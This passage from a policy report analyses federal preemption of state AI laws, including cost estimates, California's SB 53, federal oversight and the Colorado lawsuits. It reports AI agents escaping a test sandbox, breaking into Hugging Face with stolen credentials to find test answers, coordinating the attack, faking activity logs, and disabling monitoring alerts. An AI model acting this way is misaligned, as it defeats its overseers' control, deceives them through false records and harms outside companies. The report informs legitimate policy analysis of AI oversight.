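Most of the estimate comes from the last step. The 1.5 percent figure is from Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon compared an economy that uses AI with one that has none. He estimated how fast businesses would adopt AI from the spread of earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing, and did not account for state laws. CCIA attributed the entire gain to preemption, which would be correct only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy for a decade.

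CCIA's text doesn't support that assumption. CCIA predicts that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without preemption, and its calculation for contractors uses a difference of 20 percent. The table shows the estimate under smaller effects.

| Assumed effect of preemption | Extra tax revenue | Cheaper contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's assumptions: all of AI's economic gain, and 20 percent more use by contractors | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
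| Both effects halved | $280 billion | $20 billion | $300 billion |
| 20 percent in both parts | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| 10 percent in both parts | $56 billion | $20 billion | $76 billion |
| No effect | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Using CCIA's 20 percent figure throughout cuts the total by three quarters. Even that figure is a guess, since CCIA offers no evidence for it.

An academic forecast and an official one also conflict with the estimate. In an analysis he calls very preliminary, Arnon found that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA's tax figure for preemption alone is 40 percent higher, although the two aren't strictly comparable because deficits also depend on spending. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which forecasts the budget for Congress, expects generative AI to raise productivity as more businesses use it.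 It based that forecast on the laws in place in December 2025, when no federal statute preempted state AI laws.

CCIA calls its estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's benefits, but that choice has no bearing on how much of the benefit depends on preemption. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. The estimated tax revenue nearly tripled between the two versions, and the estimated savings on contracts fell by 40 percent, after CCIA switched to different forecasts of AI's benefits. CCIA did not measure how state laws affect AI adoption in either version.

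The estimate also assumes that Congress would remove all state laws that specifically target AI. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in force, so its supporters couldn't claim most of the savings even if CCIA were right.

### Products kept out of a state

Some companies have withdrawn products because of a state law. Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported that the therapy app Ash blocked its users in Illinois and showed them a message urging them to email their legislators. Another app, Earkick, stayed but changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive called parts of the Illinois law "very muddy". Other companies told Shastri they would change nothing until the law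 became clearer.

Ash's users in Illinois lost a product, but legislators wanted that result. In the University of Illinois interview *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by IGPA, Gerke took the withdrawals as a sign that the law was having an effect. The ban itself caused the loss, and a national ban would have forced Ash out of every state. The patchwork limited the loss in this case because Ash could remain available in other states.

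A ban like this can still do harm. Shastri describes a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. After eight weeks, people who used it had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who didn't. Staff monitored every conversation and stepped in when the chatbot gave a bad answer, so the result may not apply to an app that runs unsupervised. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, complained that Illinois offers developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. Either Congress or the Illinois legislature could create one.

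The patchwork itself would slow AI development if a company could follow each state's law separately but dropped or delayed a product because it couldn't manage them all together. CCIA predicts this outcome in both versions of its estimate, but it doesn't name a company that has dropped or delayed a product for this reason.

### Comparing AI use between states

The best way to test whether a law reduces AI use is to compare use in the same state before and after the law takes effect, then check whether use in other states changed in the same way over the same period. Researchers have done very little of this for AI laws.

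*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this design to study candidates' use of AI-generated content. It counts candidates as regulated if their election took place after their state's law came into force. It compares them with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. This controls for lasting differences between states, such as political culture, and for nationwide changes, such as better image generators. The study makes the comparison separately for federal, state and municipal races.

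Researchers would learn little about model developers from an effect on campaign material, but others could use the same method to study Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. They could survey employers in Colorado and in similar states before and after that date to see whether fewer Colorado employers use AI to screen applicants than the trend elsewhere would predict.

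Most of the other evidence compares states with one another, not before and after a law. *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compared the number of AI laws in each state with how often people there searched for generative AI tools. It concluded that state laws do not hinder public interest in AI and may even encourage it.

This is weak evidence. Searching for ChatGPT isn't the same as using it in a business. People in states with large technology industries may search for AI more often, and their legislators may also pass more laws about it, without either causing the other. The number of laws is also a poor measure of the burden they impose. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports that much state AI legislation concerns funding and economic development, which could easily increase the use of AI.

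Data on AI use raises the same problem of cause and effect. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares how much people in each state use Anthropic's Claude, relative to the working-age population. The District of Columbia came first, followed by Utah, California, New York and Virginia. California and New York are among the most active states in regulating AI, so regulation hasn't kept their residents from using it. But richer states also use Claude more. A state with 1 percent higher output per person scored 1.8 percent higher on average, so California might have scored even higher with fewer AI laws.

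Business use of AI varied less between states. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) used Census Bureau surveys that ask firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and found that the differences were "small and not meaningful". The paper dates from May 2025, when adoption was much lower and most of the important state laws had not yet taken effect, so it is more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as a test of those laws.

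### Growth in investment and new companies

Even a careful comparison of investment in developers between states would miss much of these laws' effect. Chatbot laws apply wherever a company has users, so a startup in Texas with users in California has the same duties under California's law as a startup in San Francisco. If that law worried investors, it would reduce funding for both companies, and a comparison of Texas with California would show no difference. A startup that left California would keep its duties unless it gave up its Californian users, so the number of companies that move is a poor measure of the burden these laws impose.

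Opponents of preemption often point to the national trend, arguing that investment in AI grew while state laws multiplied. Startup formation grew too. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after generative AI spread, industries with more tasks suited to it had 20 percent more startup formation than less exposed industries. The growth extended to regions with little venture capital. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that venture investors moved toward smaller, more frequent investments, which helped more companies form.

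So far, these results are hard to reconcile with CCIA's prediction that fragmentation will make AI innovation "slow to a crawl". But they don't show that the laws were harmless, because both studies measured the effects of AI, not of regulation. Suppose investors funded 700 AI startups one year and 900 the next, but would have funded 1,000 in the second year without the state laws. The number of startups funded would have grown by 29 percent even though the laws prevented 100 more from being funded.

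Timing weakens the argument further. The first of the three frontier laws, California's, has applied only since January 2026. Investors may have anticipated the laws, but growth before 2026 mostly shows how AI companies performed without these duties.

### Evidence from privacy law

The most prominent estimate of what state privacy laws cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Congress to preempt them. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) claims that fifty state laws would cost businesses over $1 trillion more in ten years than a single federal law.

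In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) counted the privacy restrictions each state passed between 2003 and 2021. They gave each state a score by adding its own restrictions to those of every other state, with more weight given to states with large consumer, finance and advertising industries. They then compared these scores with the profits of each state's industries, adjusting for how much data each industry uses. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. California's 2018 privacy law added ten restrictions, so they estimated that it costs businesses in the state 3.9 percent of profits, or $46 billion a year.

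The forecast is based on every state passing a law with ten, four or two restrictions. Together, the fifty laws would cost $239 billion a year, including $112 billion from laws in states other than the one where a business is located. The $1 trillion figure comes from these out-of-state costs.

This method measures the number of restrictions and not how much the laws differ. Fifty identical laws would get the same scores as fifty different ones with as many restrictions, even though a company could comply with identical laws by doing most of the work once. The claim that a federal law would save money also depends on how strict it would be. Applying the same 0.39 percent to a single national law gives these results:

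| Privacy rules | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Fifty state laws, as Castro and colleagues forecast | $239 billion |
| One federal law with two restrictions | $62 billion |
| One federal law with four restrictions | $124 billion |
| One federal law with ten restrictions, like California's | $309 billion |

A federal law as strict as California's would cost more than the patchwork of state laws, according to the think tank's own figures. Most of the promised savings come from giving people in California, Colorado and Virginia weaker protection than their states would.

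Castro and colleagues controlled for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If businesses in heavily regulated states earned lower profits for some other reason, such as high rents, that difference would wrongly appear as an effect of privacy law. The study of campaign content avoids this problem by comparing each state with itself.

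Privacy law is a better guide to rules on automated decisions than to frontier rules, because it covers businesses in most industries while the frontier laws cover a handful of developers. Even privacy law doesn't cover every business. Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that compliance costs will make a local coffee shop owner "think twice" about using AI to expand into other states, but few coffee shops would fall under California's privacy law as Castro and colleagues described it in 2022. It applied only to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, traded the data of more than 50,000 residents, or earned most of their revenue from selling data.

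The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also comes up in this debate because economists have studied whether it drove apps off the market and reduced venture investment. Those studies concern the effects of strict rules rather than differing ones. Castro and colleagues point out that one of the GDPR's main purposes was to harmonize the member states' laws, so European companies got one set of rules in place of a patchwork. If the GDPR did drive apps away, a single American law with similar duties could do the same.

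## What state laws and federal action have each delivered on safety

Supporters of state AI laws argue that they protect the public while federal action is weak. The best test of this claim so far is California's SB 53, the only one of the three frontier laws in force in 2026. In the law's first year, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems.

### What SB 53 added to voluntary practice

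SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the leading companies were already doing so. CSIS notes that 20 of them signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which call for such frameworks. California acknowledges the earlier practice on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports, but adds that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

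A framework on OpenAI's website in 2026 is weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. But the law did make it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. Brookings describes the act as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into public accountability.

The law does little to make those commitments demanding. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material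 changes to their frameworks, which makes it easier to see when they weaken a promise but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

The first official figures on incident reports are due in 2027, when Cal OES must start publishing anonymized annual totals (McGuireWoods, 2025). The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state can share them with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The annual summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity (statute text, Counsel Stack), so Californians may learn how many incidents occurred but not what happened in any of them.

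Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem, pointing out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

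A February 2026 complaint shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model had reached that risk level, but the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI disputed the claim.

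To settle the dispute, the attorney general would have to interpret OpenAI's own document and find out which safeguards the company was using. The Midas Project could only compare OpenAI's public statements with one another. Still, that comparison matters more under SB 53, because before 2026 a gap between a company's framework and its conduct would have embarrassed the company without violating a frontier safety law.

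### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the test's answers.

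Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI realized its own test was responsible.

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in the act require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in injured nobody.

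The fourth kind is deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover agents that faked their logs. An April test of Anthropic's Mythos comes closer to meeting the exclusion, because a researcher had challenged the model to escape from an isolated system.

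The state would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on another company is some evidence of that, since the act lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe. Cal OES may have been right, but the text leaves room for doubt, and a cautious developer would have filed a report. New York and Illinois define deception similarly, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same question in all three states.

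KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. KQED's account doesn't name Cal OES as one of them. OpenAI also announced the attack publicly on July 21, sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required. A mandatory report would have added little to what the public learned about this attack.

Mandatory reporting could have mattered more for earlier incidents. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. That month, its agents also hijacked a German website. The public learned of the hijacking only when Reuters reported it months later, and Mission Local found that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. If OpenAI had been required to report its problems in May, state officials could have asked about its testing environment before the July attack.

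Cal OES defends the threshold by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary data breaches, which could overwhelm officials with reports. But a law on catastrophic risk could require a report when a model attacks another company without being instructed to, and still exclude most breaches. The EU's Code of Practice has a lower threshold that covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

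Another incident seems to fit SB 53 better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents were doing ordinary work at the time, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for tests. Whether it had to report the incident would depend on what the agents did and how much risk that revealed.

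In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53's safeguards to models in training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

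SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in time, but OpenAI would have had less control over the investigation afterward. The company let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the attack, but only the period from June 26 to July 13. They agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Illinois auditors will have a legal right of access, but only to check compliance with the act.

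### The attorney general's lawsuit

California has acted more forcefully under its older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither law is specific to AI, and CBS News mentions no claim under SB 53.

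The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. In the lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers risky. He also doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, which would be difficult if the framework promised little.

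The investigation also appears to have uncovered more than SB 53's reporting system did. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta's office says OpenAI has still left detailed questions unanswered.

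Bonta still has to prove his allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, and that the company has worked constructively with his office. The suit came four months after the attack, but it can protect the public from later attacks if a court orders better safeguards or if other developers improve theirs to avoid being sued.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53's whistleblower protections could help the state's case, because they could cover safety staff who respond. Without information from those employees, the state would depend more on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

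At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, the Associated Press reports. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't block California's suit because the suit relies on general law. The state's most forceful action on frontier safety therefore doesn't depend on the kind of law that Congress is most likely to preempt.

### Federal tests and promises

The federal government's main safety work on frontier models is testing. CAISI, the federal center that evaluates AI models, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models' capabilities and national security implications before release. No federal statute requires developers to sign these agreements.

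The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, described a process in which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". But the executive order that followed in June created a voluntary program in which companies give the government access to models before release. The order doesn't require companies to prove that their models are safe.

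President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments resemble parts of the Illinois law, but NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding. A company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord, though it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger.

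The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting an inquiry into AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and take companies to court, so the inquiry has legal force that the testing agreements and the accord lack. It could also give the accord some force indirectly if a company falsely told customers it was following it. But the inquiry is only an investigation, and the law behind it doesn't specify how developers should test or contain a model.

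The federal government has also used its export powers. On June 12 it issued a directive blocking people who aren't U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. No state frontier law lets officials restrict a model in this way. The directive left the models' testing and security to Anthropic.

| | Does it bind developers? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
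| SB 53's framework duty | Yes, large ones | The attorney general, with help from whistleblowers and the press | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53's incident reports | Yes, but only for incidents the act defines | Cal OES, which depends on developers and the public to report | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| California's nuisance and unfair competition laws | Yes | The attorney general, who can issue subpoenas | Court-ordered changes and financial remedies |
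| CAISI testing agreements | Developers choose whether to sign | CAISI, by testing models | No statutory penalty |
| June 2026 access order | No | Federal officials, if a company gives them access | None for declining to take part |
| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors and a presidential appointee | None in law |
| FTC inquiry | The law against unfair and deceptive practices does | FTC staff | The FTC can sue |
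| June 2026 export directive | Yes | Federal export authorities | Civil or criminal penalties |

Congress has added little oversight so far. Some members demanded key records from OpenAI after the July attack, but Mission Local reported in September that they had received little. That may change in January, when the incoming Democratic majority's committees will be able to issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that the majority plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

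### The value of federal expertise

State laws impose stronger legal duties on developers, but the federal government has information and skills that states lack. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers may need classified knowledge of how such weapons work and who is trying to make them. CAISI can test a model directly and work with agencies that hold this knowledge, whereas Cal OES receives a developer's own summary of the risks. A developer could meet every disclosure duty in SB 53 and still fail to notice that its model was dangerous.

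California is trying to build more expertise. Bonta has described an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in his office, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Cal OES has also hired a contributor to a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. More staff would help the state question developers' claims but would not give it access to federal intelligence.

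NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor with access to the company's staff and records could have discovered that without classified information. Federal testing before a model's release might have come too late, because one of the models in the attack was still unreleased and OpenAI was running its own tests. Neither OpenAI's testing agreement with CAISI nor its duties under SB 53 prevented the attack.

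*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies manage the risks and disclose what they do, and public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. As a way to gather evidence, SB 53 has been useful partly because its failure to cover the July attack exposed a gap that legislators can fix, though this does not protect people whose systems are attacked before they do.

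In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws also asked developers to negotiate a voluntary safety pact and let outside experts verify it. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that the pact should not replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### Evidence that a law prevented harm

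Comparing harm between states can't show whether a frontier law works, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A company's internal records would be better evidence. For example, they might show that managers approved a risky test, then built a safer testing environment after a lawyer warned them that the test would violate the company's published framework. If the new environment later stopped a model's attempt to escape, the state could credibly claim that its law had prevented an attack. The claim would be much weaker if engineers had already planned the same change for other reasons.

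An incident report could also prevent another incident. A developer might tell Cal OES that its agents had escaped through a flaw in widely used software. Cal OES could pass the report to federal cybersecurity officials, who could warn other companies. If another developer then fixed the flaw in its own systems before its agents escaped, the dates of the report, the warning and the repair would show what the law had contributed.

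Cal OES's annual totals won't provide this kind of evidence, because a rise in reports could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that companies had got better at detecting and reporting problems. The Illinois audits should reveal more from 2028, because they will show whether each developer followed its framework and whether its compliance improves from year to year. Better compliance would show that developers had changed their conduct, but it would show a reduction in risk only if the commitments in their frameworks were effective.

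Federal testers could meet the same standard more easily. If CAISI found a dangerous weakness that a developer's own staff had missed, and a second test showed that the developer had fixed it before release, the results would be strong evidence that testing had reduced a risk. The public could judge that evidence only if CAISI or the developer published it.

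## Whether the president, agencies or courts can set state laws aside

A developer must obey a valid state law until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress, and xAI has sued to block three of them.

Ignoring a state law in the hope that someone will override it is risky. For example, a large frontier developer might publish no safety framework when New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 because it expects Congress to preempt the act. The state can seek penalties if Congress does nothing, and even preemption in 2028 may not cancel penalties for 2027. In April, Cooley advised companies to keep preparing for state deadlines, although it noted little enforcement so far.

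Overriding AI-specific laws would not stop suits under general consumer law. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws on October 14, 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order does not override any state law, because the Constitution gives that power to federal statutes and the rules agencies make under them, not to a president's policy. EPIC's Alan Butler wrote within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", Broadband Breakfast reports. The order instead directs federal agencies to pressure the states.

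| Section | Instruction | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Created in January, merged into a broader task force in the fall |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026 | Apparently still awaited in late April |
| 5 | Commerce denies some broadband money to listed states, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | The broadband penalty depends on the list |
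| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | The FCC's 90-day deadline starts when Commerce publishes the list |
| 7 | The FTC explains by March 11 when its ban on deception preempts state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | Proposed on July 1, not final by November 29 |
| 8 | White House advisers recommend a preemption law to Congress | Framework published on March 20 |

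The Justice Department announced the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). Challenging state laws was meant to be its "sole responsibility". The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April and backed the company against Minnesota in August. In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). The new task force can still bring civil suits, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a much wider mission that includes foreign hackers, criminal organizations and fraud. The same lawyers must now divide their time between that work and suits against states.

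Commerce's list matters mainly because other parts of the order depend on it. At a minimum, it must identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. S&P Global expected the list to guide the Justice Department's lawsuits, but being listed would not make a law any less binding. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), published six weeks after the deadline, describes the list only as something Commerce had been due to produce.

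The order's exemption for child safety laws, in section 8, limits only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt. Section 3 does not stop the Justice Department from opposing such a law in court. The department sided with xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images, even though the state defends the ban partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material.

### Conditions on federal grants

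The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion. The order makes listed states ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money left over after states pay to build networks. This applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but the order does not define that extent.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not so harsh that states have no real choice. In 2012, the Court found it coercive to threaten states with the loss of all their federal Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. Withholding leftover broadband funds is much closer to the highway case.

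It is harder to show that the condition relates to the purpose of the money. Drunk driving by teenagers makes highways less safe, but a Colorado employer's duty to explain a rejected job application has little to do with laying broadband cable. In anticipation of this objection, the order requires Commerce to describe how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the applications that use them.

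States also have the more basic argument that Trump set this condition, whereas Congress set the highway one. During his first term, several federal appeals courts ruled that the executive branch could not add immigration conditions to police grants without authority from Congress, though one disagreed. Commerce can answer that the 2021 law gives it some control over how states use BEAD money. But in 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium tied to broadband funds, so Commerce would struggle to argue that Congress wanted this condition.

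Even a lawful funding condition would leave the state law in effect, and a state could refuse the money and keep enforcing it. Section 5 also lets agencies explore agreements in which a state promises not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant. Such a promise would not help a company that users had sued under Oregon's chatbot law.

### Preemption under existing federal law

Federal law can displace state law by implication when a company can't obey both, when the state law obstructs the purpose of a federal statute, or when Congress has left no room for state rules on the subject. An agency can therefore argue for preemption without a new statute, but only if an existing one conflicts with the state law.

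On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" to the extent that they conflict with federal law. The FTC relies on its general power to stop deceptive business practices. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to try to answer accurately. A developer that steers answers toward some other goal, such as an ideology or lower legal risk, may deceive them unless it discloses this clearly. A state law that makes the developer steer answers can therefore push it toward violating federal law.

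EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The closest precedent, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), supports much of that objection. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed that its approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court did not defer to this claim and looked for an actual conflict. It found none, because the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without breaking federal law.

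The FTC's theory has a similar weakness. A developer can avoid deceiving consumers, and so obey both the state law and the FTC Act, by telling them plainly that it designed the system to do something other than give the best possible answer. Companies would dislike giving the prominent, repeated notices the FTC wants, but they could still comply with both laws. The commission would have to argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which Congress wrote to protect consumers rather than to guarantee developers' freedom.

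The proposal also came seven weeks after Colorado had replaced the law at its center, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The new act imposes no duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, so it gives a developer much less reason to adjust a model's answers. The theory barely applies to the frontier laws, because they regulate reports and procedures.

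Some opponents think the FTC's proposal is itself unconstitutional. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, that protection limits the FTC as well as Colorado.

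An FCC disclosure standard would threaten the frontier laws more directly, because it would cover the same subject. But the FCC's power comes from statutes on communications by wire and radio. In 2019, a federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* that the agency could not bar state net-neutrality rules after it had given up its own authority to impose such rules on broadband service. The FCC would therefore have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI models, and Congress has never passed one that clearly does.

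### The Colorado lawsuits

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over the state's 2024 act. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes the complaint. xAI claimed that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to redesign or retrain its Grok model to reflect the state's views on fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. It also claimed that the act regulated business outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce.

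The Justice Department joined the lawsuit two weeks later with a different argument, that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex. It also attacked an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. The equal protection claim doesn't depend on states having different laws. If it is right, a national law with the same terms would also be unconstitutional.

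The court has not ruled on any of these claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 27 responds to a joint motion in which the parties, including Colorado, agreed to a temporary stay, although many accounts describe the order as blocking the law. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to wait until the state adopted final rules for the act or its replacement, then request an injunction within 28 days. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after the court decided that request.

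Colorado adopted rules for the replacement, SB 26-189, on November 19. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI now has 28 days to seek an injunction and amend its complaint, but may choose not to. If the period runs from November 19, it ends on December 17. The rules still need an attorney general's opinion and publication, so the parties could dispute when the period starts.

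Companies covered by the new act must still comply from January 1, 2027, even though the attorney general can't yet enforce it, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects them from later penalties for violations during the pause. The order restrains only the attorney general, so a rejected job applicant can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws.

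The rewrite removed the main target of both complaints. xAI could still object to the documentation and notices that the new act requires, but first it would have to show that the act covers Grok, despite its exclusion for general-purpose chatbots.

### Interstate commerce after the pork case

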